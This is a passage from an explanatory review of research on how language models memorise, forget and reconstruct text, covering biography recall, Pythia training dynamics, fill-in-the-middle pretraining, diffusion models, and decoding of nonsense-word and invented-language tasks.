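Recall also depends on how much of the text the prompt includes. Some of the inserted texts were biographies of invented people, with details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. After training on 16 copies of a biography, a larger Hubble model identified a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when given most of the rest of the text, but did much worse when given only the person's name. A model that has memorised a text evidently can't always use a single fact from it without the surrounding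 words.

Wei and colleagues trained another model on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. When the repetition count was high, this model was better at supplying details from the name alone. The paraphrases had taught it facts it could use in a new context, whereas exact repetition had strengthened the memory of particular wording. But after training on paraphrased exam questions, the model still failed to answer the originals.

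Adding test questions to the training data sometimes even made a model worse at answering them. Models that had seen multiple-choice questions from a common-sense test did worse on fill-in-the-blank versions of those questions than on questions they had never seen.

### How a model keeps or loses a text during training

A model can also forget a text. Wei and colleagues trained several one-billion-weight models on data where the inserted texts appeared during only part of training. The final model had not memorised the texts when all the copies came in the first quarter of training. When they came in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model trained on the same copies spread throughout.

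In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied why some texts need many more copies than others to be memorised. They followed sequences that the Pythia models had memorised, both recited (at least six copies) and recollected (fewer than six). As controls, they chose unmemorised sequences with similar numbers of copies.

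Each step of training changes the weights slightly, and this affects the model's prediction error, or loss, on every text. Eichin and colleagues split the effect on a given sequence into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity) × (size of the weight change) × (alignment).

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss on the sequence responds to changes in the weights. Alignment is 1 if the weight change is in the direction that reduces that loss fastest, 0 if it doesn't affect the loss, and −1 if it increases the loss as fast as possible.

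The researchers first measured how much a sequence benefits from training on itself. In the one-billion-weight model, this alignment was about 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for the controls. They then measured the effect of training on other texts. For recited sequences, alignment became negative early and kept falling, so other training data were continually overwriting what the model had learned, and each new copy of the sequence restored it. For recollected sequences, alignment with other training data stayed close to zero, which may be why the model kept them after so few exposures.

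The explanation is plausible, but the evidence has some weaknesses. Each group had only 32 sequences, and the recollected ones were in their group because the model had kept them. The researchers also had to simulate the training steps, because Pythia's developers did not release all the information needed to recreate them.

Pythia did much of its memorising early. Its loss on recited sequences diverged from its loss on the controls after about 256 steps, and its loss on recollected sequences did so after about 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the sequences it would eventually memorise, almost twice the share for the controls. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at around the same time, so its memorisation and general language skill developed together.

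This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that models forget texts they see only early in training. A sequence that the model recites can recur until the end of training, and the later copies keep the model from forgetting what it learned from the first ones.

Tirumala and colleagues (2022) reported that larger models memorise faster and forget less. Eichin and colleagues later confirmed that larger models forget less, but did not confirm that they memorise faster. If Eichin and colleagues are right, larger models recall more in part because they retain more of what they have learned.

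They also found that 10% to 20% of the sequences earlier researchers had recorded as memorised by Pythia no longer passed the word-for-word test, usually because a few tokens differed. Tiny numerical differences between computers are probably the cause. The error is small when researchers compare thousands of sequences, but it makes a single pass or failure less informative.

### Training a model to fill gaps

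Most models learn to predict a text from left to right, but some developers also train them to fill in a missing middle. Software cuts a document into three parts and moves the middle one to the end, so the model has the text on both sides of the gap before it predicts the missing part.

To test how gap filling affects recall, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two models on the same data, each with three billion weights, one in the usual way and one with gap filling. The data included excerpts from Project Gutenberg books, repeated between 1 and 128 times. The researchers gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated its probability of producing the next 32 exactly. Out of about 337,000 passages, 3,279 reached the usual 0.1% threshold with the ordinary model and 2,230 with the gap-filling model.

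The ordinary model recalled more when there were few copies, but each further copy added less, much like the logarithmic trend from 2022. The gap-filling model's recall rose more steadily and was slightly ahead at 128 copies. The researchers suggest that the models differ because ordinary training presents every copy in the same order, while gap filling cuts each one in a different place. The gap-filling model then has to predict different parts from different surroundings, so it takes longer to learn any one continuation. With longer endings, it needed more copies to catch up.

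Von Arx and Dieudonné also tested whether the text before or after a gap helps the model more. The gap-filling model was missing about 4.8 bits per token when given 100 tokens before the gap and none after it, and about 5.9 when all 100 came after it. Replacing the true text before the gap with an unrelated passage nearly eliminated recall, while replacing the text after it reduced recall much less.

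In Shannon's experiment, a person guessed letters almost as well from the text after them as from the text before. The gap-filling model was less able to use the text after a gap, probably because it still had to write the missing words from left to right and needed a starting point. A clue can therefore be informative even if a particular model has not learned to use it.

### Restoring damaged sentences as the training data grow

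Language diffusion models learn to restore corrupted text. *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (Pham, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) studies a type in which training replaces some of a text's tokens with random ones and the model learns to predict the originals. To write something new, the model starts with random tokens and corrects them over many steps.

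Pham and colleagues trained models of several sizes on increasing fractions of a standard language dataset. They damaged sentences from the training data and sentences kept out of it, and measured the share of damaged tokens each model restored. With little training data, the models restored the training sentences perfectly but did badly on the unseen ones, often changing even undamaged tokens. As the training data grew, the share restored fell for the training sentences and rose for the unseen ones, until the two were equal. Larger models needed more data to reach that point.

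This comparison is much better controlled than the nine pairs of nonsense-word passages, because the included and excluded sentences came from the same dataset and did not differ systematically. As the dataset grew, recall gave way to generalisation, until training on a particular sentence no longer helped the model to restore it, on average.

The model was then far from restoring every sentence exactly. Many of its replacements were wrong but fitted the grammar and meaning. The tokens it restored correctly were usually those it predicted with very high confidence. The researchers suggest that some of these are function words, fixed grammatical structures and common idioms.

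Pham and colleagues describe their models as associative memories, systems that settle on a stored pattern when given a damaged version of it. They suggest that unseen sentences come to act like stored patterns too, but acknowledge the simpler explanation that the model may just be predicting the damaged words from the undamaged ones. They stress that restoring a damaged training sentence isn't the same as extracting it, because the damaged version already supplies much of the text. The models were small, the smallest having about 24 million weights, so the dataset size at which the two rates meet can't be applied directly to large commercial models.

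### Which models can decode nonsense-word passages

Translating a passage in which nearly every content word is missing is much harder than restoring a few damaged tokens. Lupyan and Yang tried the harder task with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma, an open reasoning model with seven billion weights, and commercial models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro.

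The reported comparison is brief and doesn't give a score for each model. Base models could not do the task, instruction-tuned models without reasoning did it badly, and only reasoning models succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, followed by GPT-5.1. Passages that were hard for one reasoning model also tended to be hard for another, with a correlation of about 0.7. This suggests that difficulty depends largely on how much information a passage's skeleton preserves.

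Lupyan and Yang conclude that the ability seems to require a large amount of pretraining, because smaller models and models without reasoning largely failed. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't isolate pretraining. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro probably differ from Gemma in size and in the amount and quality of their pretraining data. They also had different training after pretraining, and they can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap.

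The two versions of Gemma come closer to a controlled comparison, since they differ only in their later training. But the prompt instructed the model to translate the passage, so the base model might have continued the nonsense even if it had learned everything it needed to translate it.

A fairer test for a base model would show it a few completed translations first, or measure probabilities instead of asking for a translation. If the model gave an original passage a much higher probability after the matching nonsense version than after a different one, it would have extracted useful information from the nonsense. Ma and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model has stored and what it will write. In their work, further training restored an instruction-tuned model's recall of *Alice*.

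Running one model with different amounts of reasoning could isolate the effect of thinking time. Lupyan and Yang ran GPT-5.1 at several reasoning settings, but their published analysis covers only the medium one.

Reasoning is likely to help, because a model that answers immediately has to choose its first words before writing down any guess about the subject. A reasoning model can write down a guess that a passage is about football, try a meaning for a repeated nonsense word everywhere it occurs, and start again if the meaning doesn't fit. Writing out intermediate steps also greatly improved GPT-4's results on shift ciphers.

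To measure the effect of pretraining itself, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on different amounts of the same data. They would then need to give every model the same later training and the same amount of reasoning, and test it on passages kept out of the data.

All these results are for particular models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and Lupyan and Yang last revised their paper in May 2026. The base and instruction-tuned models that failed date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models of the same types may do better.

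### Following the rules of an invented language

Model size does seem to help with some narrower tasks involving invented words. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models interpret an invented word when its meaning conflicts with its grammatical setting. For example, a word for a container can stand for its contents, as when someone "drinks a whole bottle". The models could work out the invented word's meaning from earlier context, and larger models interpreted such phrases more like people do.

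English speakers say "the boy is asleep" but avoid "the asleep boy", and they extend this restriction to invented adjectives of the same type. The same paper found that the models followed the restriction with familiar adjectives but not with invented ones. This doesn't necessarily mean they couldn't apply the rule, because they may not have classified the invented adjectives as the restricted type.

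The effect of reasoning is easier to see in Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues' *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026). They described the rules of invented languages in ordinary English and asked models to apply them without example answers. In one translation task, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future in the first language, but the future, past and present in the second, so copying an ending unchanged always gives the wrong tense. Models had to follow about 15 such rules at once. A harder version had about 17 and required answers made mostly of digits and punctuation, with no characters in common with the prompt.

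Each model attempted each task 50 times. The scores below combine how often a model matched the answer exactly with how close it came, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Answers in letters | Answers in digits and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 70B, base model | 0.20 | 0.01 |

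The first two rows are the most useful because they show the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning made a small difference to the easier task and doubled the score on the harder one. With reasoning on, Qwen sometimes produced the whole answer without error.

Llama had more than twice as many weights as Qwen or OLMo but scored lowest. It was also the only base model, and another task suggests that following instructions was a large part of its problem. Given a list of rare letter pairs, the models were asked to write either an ordinary English story or one in a language built from those pairs. In GPT-4o's typical ordinary story, 0.2% of letter pairs came from the list, compared with 57% when it was told to use them. Llama hardly used them in either case, even though they were in the prompt. The base models that failed to translate nonsense may therefore also have had trouble following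 the instruction.

Zimmerman and colleagues found that models with more weights tended to score lower, but this finding rests on only five sets of results and an unconfirmed size for GPT-4o. They did not choose the models for a controlled comparison of size, and they treat the combined scores as exploratory. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the low scores on the harder task don't establish what models can do at the end of 2026.

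The tasks also differ from reconstruction because the prompt contained every rule the models needed, so a model that applied the rules carefully could get the right answer. A nonsense-word passage doesn't come with rules for recovering the original wording, so even long reasoning may not determine it.
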